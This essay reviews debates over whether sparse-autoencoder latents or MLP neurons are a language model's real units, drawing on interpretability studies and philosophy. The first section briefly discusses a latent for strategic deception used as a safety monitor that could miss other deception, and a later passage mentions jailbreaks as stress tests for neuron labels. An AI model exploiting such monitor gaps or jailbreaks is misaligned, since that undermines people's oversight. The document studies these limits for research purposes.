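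In an online post about whether SAEs recover a model's own features, Stefan Heimersheim raises the same worry about language models. Suppose a model never saw Wikipedia in training, but researchers train an SAE on its activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE would probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, even though the model had no dedicated direction for it. In a second example, an SAE trained on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk might learn a latent that fires on strategic deception. If the deception came from a more general feature for power dynamics, a safety monitor based on the latent would miss other kinds of deception that the feature produces.

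Heimersheim thinks that a real feature should leave a mark on the network's weights, as the features in the toy model did, and proposes a test. A person receives five latents and five made-up directions with similar properties, and tries to tell which are which. The person may examine the network and try a single prompt, but not use the dataset. Success would show that the network processes the latents' directions differently from others, which a description of the text alone could not explain.

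One realist reply is that the animal network is unusual because it has only one task. A language model has thousands, and each passage involves few of them. Variables such as furriness might all be active when the topic is animals but would be inactive during a passage of Latin or computer code, so they would be sparse across all text. A dictionary of limited size would also do better to use 50 latents for the variables than 1,000 for individual animals, because it also needs latents for every other topic. This reply is good for small dictionaries but becomes weaker as dictionaries grow and have room for the thousand animals.

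Another reply is that a model trained to predict text has to learn the regularities of text, so its structure should often match that of the data. Heimersheim accepts that this is likely for common concepts but doubts that the match is one-to-one. The shuffled-weight control and the effects of the code-error latent, both described in the last section, also suggest that latents depend on what the model has learned. But neither result establishes where one latent should end and the next begin, and the giraffe latent would probably pass both kinds of test.

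Some of those boundaries come from the training text. Dorrell tested an SAE that others had trained on the activations of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, as it processed English web pages. On similar English text, none of the 14 million pairs of latents checked broke the conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent that picked out French loan words in English fired widely on French text, including every time a latent for words like "as" fired. It had picked out a narrow category only because French was rare in the training text.

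### Six features or nine latents

Lewis Smith, the Google DeepMind researcher who distinguished the weak and strong feature hypotheses, gives an example of how a large dictionary can go wrong. A network represents coloured shapes using three directions for red, blue and green and three for circle, triangle and square. It represents a red circle by adding the red direction to the circle direction. These six features combine into nine possible coloured shapes, and an SAE with enough latents may learn one for each coloured shape rather than one for each feature.

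This happens because the loss includes a penalty on the latents' total activation. Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and of length one. A dictionary of six latents reconstructs a red circle by firing "red" and "circle" at 1 each, for a total of 2. A dictionary of nine has a latent that points halfway between red and circle, and firing that latent alone at 1.41 gives the same reconstruction. Both reconstructions are exact, so the dictionary of nine has the lower loss because its penalty is smaller.

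The nine latents describe every activation in the data correctly but don't show how the network composes them, so nothing in the dictionary links a red circle to a red square. The dictionary also generalises badly. If the training data had contained no green squares, the six latents could still rebuild one from "green" and "square", but the other eight combination latents could not, because latents cannot subtract from a reconstruction. The problem grows with the number of options. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if each colour and shape has its own, but 100 if each combination does. Smith compares this kind of dictionary to a Jorge Luis Borges character who gives every number its own name and so has no number system.

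Dorrell shows that if an SAE has enough latents, the standard loss has an optimal solution with one latent for each data point, though points in the same direction from the fixed offset b can share one. This is a serious problem for the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that an unlimited dictionary would return the true features, because under the standard loss such a dictionary can memorise the data instead.

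One realist answer is that the nine latents work only because each colour and shape is either fully present or absent. If some circles were strongly red and others only faintly, the activations for red circles would point in many directions, and no single latent could rebuild them all exactly. This is why the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues requires feature strengths to vary freely.

The size of the dictionary matters too. Peng and colleagues imagine someone allowed only a small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves space until a tree turns up alone and the person has to describe it as the pair without the pavement. In a small dictionary, separate words soon become the better choice. The number of latents allowed to fire also matters. A top-k SAE with k = 1 must use the nine combinations, but with k = 2 it can rebuild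 everything from six latents and have three left for other purposes. In one test by Peng and colleagues, a broad latent for words starting with "a" got worse and then recovered as dictionaries grew, but the dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more latents at a time.

These answers show that an SAE with the right settings could find the six features, but choosing those settings requires knowing how many features the network has, which is what the SAE was supposed to reveal. The network's later layers would provide better evidence. If changing red to blue had the same effect on those layers for circles, triangles and squares, including combinations missing from the SAE's training data, the network would be using colour as a separate variable, whatever the dictionary contained.

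### Knowledge without a feature

In all the arguments so far, the network has features of some kind and the question is whether an SAE can find them. Smith argues more generally that a system can know something without having any component that stands for it. He takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who criticised the assumption that there is "no computation without representation". A spreadsheet represents a value explicitly, because one identifiable cell stands for it. Tacit knowledge, like the knight moves of the chess program mentioned earlier, exists only in how the whole system tends to behave.

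Smith's fuller example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess partly by searching through possible continuations. It might prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave the first a better expected result. AlphaZero must at some point register which move it has chosen, but it may not represent the reason anywhere. Goals can be tacit too. Many animals behave in ways that tend to spread their genes, through many separate habits, without representing that goal anywhere.

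He also argues that explicit representations cannot explain everything, because the explanation would never end. Suppose someone says that a chess player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board. That leaves unexplained how the player chooses a move on the mental board, which is nearly the same question. At some point, a process must produce the move without consulting anything further. Similarly, saying that a network recognises Arabic with an Arabic feature only begins to explain how it does so. The feature might respond to the alphabet alone or also to grammar, and finding out which requires examining the computation that produces it.

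This regress is a particular problem for the view that every feature has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. Some of a network's variables may have a role only within a computation, as a counter does in a program that repeats a step ten times. Such a variable could be real and still look meaningless to someone reading the passages where it is active.

In a later review of the essay, Smith called the view he had criticised "SAE realism" and said it had once been very influential but was now much less so. He thought he should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He judged that the regress had probably always been fatal to any version of the hypothesis in which each feature has a single meaning. He found it more defensible to claim that directions are the network's main internal format, whatever they mean,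 though he doubted that too. He still thought SAEs were useful for exploring and approximating a network.

The regress argument is weaker against a realist who never claimed that a feature understands anything. For the curve detectors in Inception v1, researchers could trace how earlier weights build the feature and how later neurons use it, so the explanation goes beyond a label. A network can also have tacit knowledge alongside explicit features, and Smith accepts the weak hypothesis. His argument implies that failing to find a feature for some knowledge or goal doesn't show that the network lacks it. He therefore sees searching for features as a reasonable way to find examples of worrying behaviour, but not as a way to guarantee that there is none.

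## The case that neurons are the network's real units

Realists and critics of dictionary features mostly agree that single neurons make poor units, because so many of them respond to unrelated things. That belief is the main reason researchers turned to SAEs. Nick Cammarata rejected it in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in October 2026. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that popularized the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. He now thinks that he and others misread those examples, partly because their tools were weak, and that researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, networks do have natural parts, but those parts are neurons rather than SAE latents.

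### Cats, cars and dogs

The neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars is the standard example of polysemanticity. Cammarata looked again at the images that excite it and at its connections to neighbouring layers. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), he concluded that the neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Foxes' faces and some rising flames and jets of water also excite it, while soft, round shapes suppress it. On this reading, the neuron detects one shape, and it seemed to detect two unrelated things only because people sorted the images by the names of the objects in them.

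Cammarata's other correction concerns the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In that circuit, information about cars seemed to spread over several neurons for dogs. If the network were storing cars among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read that combination back out, and Cammarata now says that none does. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no published one. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata's team traced and cut the connections and found that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, a description that often fits both cars and dogs.

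The mistake came partly from how researchers studied neurons. They often generated an image that would excite a neuron as strongly as possible, then inferred the neuron's function from it. Inception v1's training set has far more dogs than cars, and the generated images tended to drift towards dogs and stay there. The dogs were an artifact of the image generator, not of an SAE.

People can easily find something in common between two kinds of picture after the fact, so the new readings also need to make predictions. The V-shape reading predicts that foxes should excite the neuron and round things should not. But even if both readings are correct, they concern two examples from an image classifier built in 2014. They don't change the fact that the toy networks Elhage and colleagues built store features in superposition.

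### Retraining the old network

Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer, which was a further reason for pessimism. Cammarata blames the network's design. He found that with newer design improvements such as residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, even though the network's size and training data stayed the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. In a small version, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while in a large one different neurons covered particular cars.

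He then tried to force the original design into superposition by cutting one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining. He expected that, if the theory were right, such a small layer would combine unrelated features in the same neuron. Instead, the ten neurons responded to broader versions of the original features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors that had each responded to curves at a different angle.

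This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. The toy networks overlapped their features only when the features were rare. Curves and circles are common in photographs, so someone who believes in superposition might also have expected to find ten neurons for such broad, useful shapes.

Cammarata's most direct challenge to SAEs is the claim, reported by 高, that latents trained to disentangle the neurons responded several times more broadly than the neurons did. 高 infers that SAEs may have created the features they seemed to find. The blind comparison by Bricken and colleagues favored the latents. Both results could hold if an SAE helps when a network's neurons are disorderly and does harm when they are orderly. A broad latent isn't necessarily an artifact, since a network may use broad categories as well as narrow ones.

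### The audit of a language model

In most current language models, the neurons are in a part of each layer called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each neuron computes one number:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the incoming activation, g and u are directions fixed by training, and g · x is the activation's strength along g. SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, so the neuron has little effect unless g · x is positive. The neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is its output direction. If u · x is negative, so is a, and the neuron subtracts a multiple of w instead of adding one. Cammarata describes the two signs separately and calls them the neuron's poles.

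In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. The scores from 2023 were far lower. Bricken's median was 0, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis at all, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

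The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress because, as DeepTech深科技 points out, the two studies used different models, tools and criteria. Counting neurons instead of poles would also lower the newer figure, since a neuron with a different function at each pole has two functions.

Cammarata himself warns against relying too heavily on the figure, because it depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron responds to the *Titanic*, and at weaker activations also to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. The figure also depends on what counts as one job, such as whether responding to similar idioms in two languages is one job or two. Sometimes the tool makes a neuron's jobs seem unrelated. This happened with the *Titanic* neuron because the tool looked only at earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that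 the next word would be "boat".

Cammarata explains most of the remaining disorder by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related uses during training, and those uses acquire related uses of their own. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. This kind of explanation is risky because almost any two things can be connected in enough steps. One imagined chain leads from rapeseed flowers to dogs in a flower field and on to broccoli. But the hypothesis also predicts the order in which the uses appear, so researchers can test it on copies of a network saved at different stages of training. Cammarata says that the pattern holds everywhere he has watched neurons develop, including in the least legible neurons of a retrained Inception v1.

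A test on 200 randomly chosen neurons provides better evidence for the labels. AI agents used each neuron's description to write passages that should activate it and passages of similar meaning that should not. Among the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the passages meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommended a similar test with near misses for latents. The results are good evidence that the descriptions are at least partly right, but not that they cover everything the neurons do.

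### Sparse, describable and predictable

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways neurons could have turned out to be poor units. They might rarely play an identifiable part in the computation, they might respond strongly to things that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they fire.

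The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures the error of its predictions, rose by only 2.9%.

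To find out what a neuron does, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later parts of the network use its output. They then grouped the neuron's activations by similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Exceptions can be minor, such as a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

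Sorting by connections avoids one weakness of earlier studies, which grouped activating passages by what they seemed to mean to a person. The method still needs a control, because the annotators in the BERT experiment found patterns as often in random directions as in neurons. If random directions also had one tidy mode each, tidiness would be no reason to prefer neurons. Tigges and colleagues included random directions in this part of the study and concluded from the comparison that neurons are atomic units of computation.

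In the last part of the study, agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model that saw only the description judged whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the alternative was random text, which is much easier to rule out than a passage that almost makes the neuron fire. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage from the removal that a simulation could have repaired. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

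All three results are best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a typical neuron's range of values. The study's main finding about weak activations is that the model can mostly work without them.

### What a neuron adds

The studies so far mostly examine what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what the neuron contributes. A neuron always adds some multiple of the same direction w, so they can use a lens to translate w into words and see what the neuron is for.

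One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Because the two topics seem unrelated, the neuron could be mistaken for a polysemantic one. An automated description based on activating text did not mention the name.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This measures only the neuron's output, so a neuron that adds "John" for two unrelated reasons still passes. Someone who wants to know whether the model is representing the concept of passwords would learn little from such a neuron. A lens also returns words, so it would help less with a variable that has no name, such as the counter in a repeated calculation.

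Shone and Dunlap also answer two other objections to treating neurons as the network's units. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Researchers had thought that concepts change form from layer to layer, so that neurons in different layers would have no common vocabulary. The second objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that those neurons generally stand for things related to the fact. So a single neuron can have a readable meaning even if it doesn't store a fact by itself.

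### How many neurons, and on what text

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, the paper measured the fewest neurons that could be kept on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

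In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other families, by 1.4 to 6.1 times.

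Whether this counts against the neuron view depends on what "clean" means. Someone who wants a full account of one prediction has to examine more neurons as models grow, but each neuron may still be easy to understand, and larger models may simply apply more knowledge to each token. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the 286,000 neurons average about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers, whereas the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet described one layer with fewer than 300 latents per token. The comparison is rough because those SAEs only partly reconstructed the activations.

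The gap may be smaller when the aim is to explain one behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used neurons to trace the circuits behind particular behaviours. A model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons to predict ordinary text well and still rely on few of them for one narrow task.

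inneratom-ai also found that the original figure depends on what one counts. Tigges and colleagues had left alone the shared expert, a group of neurons that is active for every token. With those neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons and not 7.8%. If the rule ranks all the neurons together, the model needs 12%.

Another problem is that neurons inside experts looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead. A neuron that receives only a few kinds of token will seem to specialise in them, so much of the apparent selectivity in those two models came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

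The text used to test a neuron's label also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory of a network becomes trustworthy by predicting what happens in unfamiliar situations, where harmful behaviour is likely to come as a surprise. The post calls for tests on puzzles that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, odd tokens known to disturb models, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It also suggests a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should tell you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. A neuron label that holds on ordinary web pages could fail all of these tests.

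Other critics think the conclusion is too strong. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could know what most neurons mainly do without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer.

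### Does the architecture settle the matter?

One clear advantage of neurons over latents is that they mostly avoid the uniqueness problem described in the last section. Reordering a layer's neurons, doubling u and halving w, or reversing the signs of both leaves the network's computation unchanged. Almost any other way of mixing the neurons changes the network's behaviour, because SiLU acts on each neuron separately. Two researchers who study the same model will therefore always find the same neurons, with no dictionary size to choose, no sparsity penalty to distort the result, and no reconstruction error. If a neuron for dogs fails to fire on labradors, that is a fact about the network, whereas the same gap in a latent may come from the SAE's loss.

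Neurons are therefore real in the sense that they undoubtedly exist and affect the output, but it doesn't follow that each one is a unit of what the network represents. The network's designer decides how many neurons it has, while training determines whether each one represents a single thing. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues called the neuron the "most natural computational unit" of a network, but in the same sentence denied that it was a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata disagrees with the second claim, and knowing the architecture isn't enough to settle the disagreement.

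The per-neuron activation function favors features that line up with neurons, but not strongly enough to guarantee that they will. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, a layer has no more features than neurons and keeps the features at right angles to one another, but their directions don't line up with individual neurons. Refuting superposition therefore wouldn't be enough to show that neurons are the right units. That would take evidence about the neurons themselves, such as the tests on new text.

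Much of a language model also lies outside its neurons. The residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs, has none. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained model compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into simpler parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons while SAEs remain useful for the stream that connects them.

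Compression in the residual stream would still complicate reading the network neuron by neuron, because neurons communicate through that stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the older view that neurons are polysemantic, but the main problem they describe would remain even if every unit had one clear meaning. When many units share a narrow channel, the weights can make two units look strongly connected even though they are never active together. Such a connection plays no useful part in the model's behaviour. Tracing what happens on actual text, as Tigges and colleagues did, avoids some of these false links but makes the result depend on the text again.

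Most objections to labels for latents also apply to labels for neurons. The BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset is one example. Weak activations blur the label of the *Titanic* neuron much as they blur that of the Golden Gate latent, and the description that left out "John" is as incomplete as any published label for an SAE latent. But a neuron is a fixed object, so researchers can correct its label without wondering whether another training run of the tool would have defined the unit differently. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% figure with their own labelling study.

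## Positions between realism and artifact

Several philosophical positions offer alternatives to the usual assumption in disputes over latents and neurons that a network either has a given unit or lacks it. On Daniel Dennett's account of real patterns, a latent can be real without being a separate part of the network. Pluralists about kinds think that several ways of dividing the same network can all be correct. Instrumentalists advise researchers to use latents without deciding whether they are real.

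### Dictionaries as compressed descriptions

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defends the reality of beliefs. People predict one another well by attributing beliefs, even though a brain may contain no separate structure for each one. To explain how beliefs could still be real, Dennett uses a grid of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form alternating black and white blocks with a few strays, describing the blocks and listing the strays takes fewer bits. As the number of strays grows, this description lengthens until it is no shorter than the full list. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

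Real patterns also help people predict, so someone who uses one to bet on the next dot will beat chance. Astrology also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but Dennett remarks that the people who got rich from it did so by selling the patterns rather than betting on them.

An invented example shows how a dictionary could pass this test. Suppose activations have 4,000 entries, and an SAE with 65,536 latents leaves a quarter of their variance unexplained. The errors are then about half as spread out as the original entries, so each takes roughly one bit fewer to record at the same precision, which saves about 4,000 bits per activation. If 50 latents fire, and each takes 16 bits to identify and 8 to record its strength, the code takes 1,200 bits, which leaves a net saving of about 2,800. The description must also include the dictionary, whose directions take up about 4.2 billion bits at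 16 bits per number. The savings offset that after about 1.5 million activations, and SAEs often train on billions. But if the same reconstruction needed 200 latents, the code would take 4,800 bits, more than the 4,000 saved, and the dictionary would fail even if its labels were easy to read.

Minimising description length can select a different dictionary than minimising the usual SAE loss. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, the sparsity penalty favoured one latent for each combination of colour and shape. With ten colours and ten shapes, naming one of the 100 combinations takes as many bits as naming a colour and then a shape. But the combinations need 100 directions in the dictionary, while separate colours and shapes need only 20, so using separate latents gives the shorter description.

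Dennett's test also excludes a dictionary that memorises its data by giving every activation its own latent. He considers someone who gives each grid a name and sends only the name. A system that could name every possible grid would need names 900 bits long, the same length as the grids, so it would save nothing. Similarly, a memorising dictionary saves nothing because its directions amount to a list of the data.

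Two different dictionaries can both pass Dennett's test for real patterns. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, betting on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds further order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. Both get rich, so Dennett counts both patterns as real. The dictionaries of 1 million and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet may be related in this way, with the smaller one giving a coarser description of the same activations.

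Dennett goes further and allows real patterns to conflict. Two people might attribute different beliefs to the same woman and sometimes predict different actions. If both predict well over the long run, and neither can learn anything from the cases where the other was right, Dennett holds that there is no deeper fact about which beliefs she really has. Similarly, one SAE might classify a passage as involving deception and another might not, even though both capture real patterns.

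Such a stalemate should be rarer with networks than with people, because researchers can intervene on a network. For example, they could use steering to distinguish the two versions of the labrador latent that fire on the same passages. This evidence is compatible with Dennett's account, since he regards a predictive pattern as a causal power that experiments can test.

Realists can welcome the idea that patterns exist before anyone trains an SAE to find them. But Dennett also gives sceptics some support. He denies that a pattern must correspond to a part of the mechanism, and he points out that a process can create sharp edges where there were none. In another of his examples, black bands fade gradually into white. A simple program repeatedly picks a small window and turns all its dots to the majority colour, which produces crisp blocks. Dennett calls the edges artifacts but thinks it can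 still be reasonable to describe the result as blocks. Similarly, an SAE's threshold might draw a sharp boundary around something that varies gradually in the network, and the latent could still be a good summary of it.

Under this view, too many patterns count as real. The giraffe latent in the imaginary drawing network would qualify, because it would shorten the description of the activations and predict the drawings, even though the network uses other variables to draw. The philosopher James McAllister raised the related problem that scientific data in general contain many patterns, only some of which are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. Compression separates patterns from noise, but it doesn't identify which patterns the network uses.

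### Several correct groupings

Pluralists give more weight to the purpose of a grouping. The philosopher John Dupré argued that organisms belong to many overlapping kinds, all of them real, and that the purpose of an inquiry determines which ones matter. For example, a cook and a botanist can sort the same plants differently without either making a mistake.

Hennig (2018), in *What are the true clusters?*, takes a similar view of cluster analysis, the statistical search for groups in data. The problem is much like that of SAEs, because an algorithm takes unlabelled data and returns groups that may not reflect anything real. Hennig points out that the same objects usually fall into real categories in many ways, and that a given dataset may not reveal all of them. The difference between men and women is real, for instance, but may not show in their answers to an attitude survey. The choice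 of algorithm also matters. K-means, a common one, penalises large distances between members of a group, so it is a bad choice for finding species whose members vary widely.

Researchers have to decide what sort of group they want before they can choose a method. Hennig distinguishes realist aims, which concern structure outside the researcher's control, from constructive aims, such as compressing data or organising a database. A constructive grouping can succeed even if there is no essential difference between its groups. Dennett, by contrast, holds that if a description compresses the data, it captures a real pattern. On Hennig's view, a dictionary could compress activations very well without giving anyone a reason to think that its divisions are real.

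Hindupur and colleagues showed that each SAE design finds different things. On this view, that is acceptable as long as researchers state which kind of unit a design is meant to find. Lin and Liu's survey of interpretability papers suggests that they often don't.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply pluralism to neural networks. They reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is more real than the others. Neurons, groups of neurons and whole circuits could all be real parts of a network in the same way.

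Descriptions at different levels are easy to reconcile, however, because one can contain the other, as an organ contains cells. Six latents for colours and shapes and nine for their combinations are harder to reconcile, because they divide the same activations at the same level. A pluralist can still accept both, but only for different purposes. The nine might be convenient for counting which coloured shapes appear in a dataset, while the six would be better for predicting how the network will handle a combination it wasn't trained on.

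Pluralists agree with realists that groupings depend on more than the researcher's wishes, and with sceptics that no dictionary is the only correct one. But they struggle to explain why any dictionary should count as wrong, since every dictionary serves some purpose, even if it is only to rebuild its training data. Hennig wants scientists to let observation guide their classes and to seek agreement that a classification is legitimate and useful, though not that it is unique. Agreement alone is a weak safeguard, because a whole field can make the same mistake.

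A stricter pluralist could require researchers to state their purpose before training the SAE, then test the dictionary on evidence not used to build it. The direction halfway between cats and cars would fail for most purposes anyone would state in advance. For example, someone who used it to make a model write about cats would also get text about cars. Williams and colleagues propose judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well they mirror the network's "real" structure. This is close to instrumentalism, although a pluralist can add that a grouping succeeds because it captures a real similarity.

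### Latents as parts of meaning

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) examines whether latents can be used to show what meanings consist of. Language models represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. Grindrod and others had taken this to suggest holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Latents suggest an alternative, that the meaning of "king" combines simpler ones such as masculine, royal and leader.

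Grindrod rejects one argument for this alternative, that the latents an SAE adds up to rebuild the activation for "king" must be the parts of the word's meaning. By analogy, if you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, some strips would be identical. You could reuse them to rebuild different words, but a shared strip would have nothing to do with what the words mean.

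Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that carries the information, from its content, which is what the information is about. An SAE shows that some vehicles are approximately sums of others. It is a mistake to infer from this that their contents are sums too.

Unlike strips of paper, latents have intelligible labels, so Grindrod also looks at what they respond to. In the *Moby-Dick* phrase "growing grim about the mouth", four latents from one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries respond noticeably to "growing". Their labels are forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and physical verbs related to the body. The first label alone supplies nearly all of the word's meaning.

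This resembles a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for definitions. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, that something else should make sense by itself, but it is hard to think of anything that would fit and is not already a colour.

A random sample of latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, looks no more basic, with latents for salt, roofing materials and air conditioning. A dictionary with tens of millions of latents has more latents than there are words, so the SAE doesn't have to find a small set of basic meanings.

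Grindrod concludes that latents are meaningful units on a par with words. A salt latent has its place among neighbouring words and latents, just as the word "salt" does, and is not an ingredient of their meanings. If so, latents are compatible with holism. One problem is that there is always another direction between any two, so there might be infinitely many units. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect anything meaningful halfway between salt and air conditioning. But this is an intuition about human meanings, and it can't determine which directions the network uses as units.

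The evidence about "growing" is also limited, because Grindrod chose the example for its simplicity and it comes from a one-layer model. But the objection to the tempting argument doesn't depend on that example, and realists about features can accept the objection. A model could use a variable for Texas to work out that the answer is "Austin" even if Texas isn't part of what the word "Austin" means.

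### Using latents without believing in them

Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known modern argument for this kind of restraint in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He held that accepting a scientific theory requires believing only that it is right about what people can observe. A physicist can therefore design experiments around electrons and remain agnostic about whether they exist. Neural networks are unusual because researchers can read every activation and weight. But they can't simply read off whether the dictionary divides those activations the way the network does, and an instrumentalist about latents stays agnostic about that.

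Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, identify the work this attitude fits best, which is discovering concepts that researchers don't already have in mind. SAEs had done badly at acting on known concepts. On 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, SAE codes added no predictive power to the model's own activations. In another evaluation, prompting and further training both steered a model better than SAE latents did.

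SAEs did better at discovery. One project used latents to generate hypotheses about what makes people engage with news headlines, and found more statistically significant ones than other methods did. Suppose a latent leads a researcher to guess that headlines about protests do well. Even if the latent misses half of those headlines, the researcher can test the guess on the headlines themselves. The finding is about headlines and readers, so people can accept it without believing the latent is real.

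Agnosticism is harder to maintain when the discovery is about the network itself. Peng, Movva and colleagues also cite Anthropic's study of a model writing a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended with that word, and interventions supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme. Anyone who accepts this conclusion believes that the network represented the word in advance, but they can still doubt that the latent matches that representation exactly.

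Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Lewis Smith co-wrote, turns a similar attitude into a research policy. It recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are concrete tests that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet test directly, such as understanding future models. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few latents. It came to think it had learned little from this, because nobody knew how the amount of error related to an SAE's usefulness.

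Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few latents would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, and this was mostly false. But SAEs also revealed things nobody had been looking for, including latents that fire on a name depending on whether the model can recall facts about it. Steering with them could make a model invent an answer, or respond "I don't know" to a simple question. The team considers such visible changes in behaviour better evidence than a latent's label plus a finding that the latent has some causal effect.

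*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' cognition at different levels of abstraction. The interest in different levels is closer to pluralism than to instrumentalism. Many of Lindsey's reasons are practical, such as the growing need to investigate misbehaviour, so the change is not in itself evidence that features are unreal.

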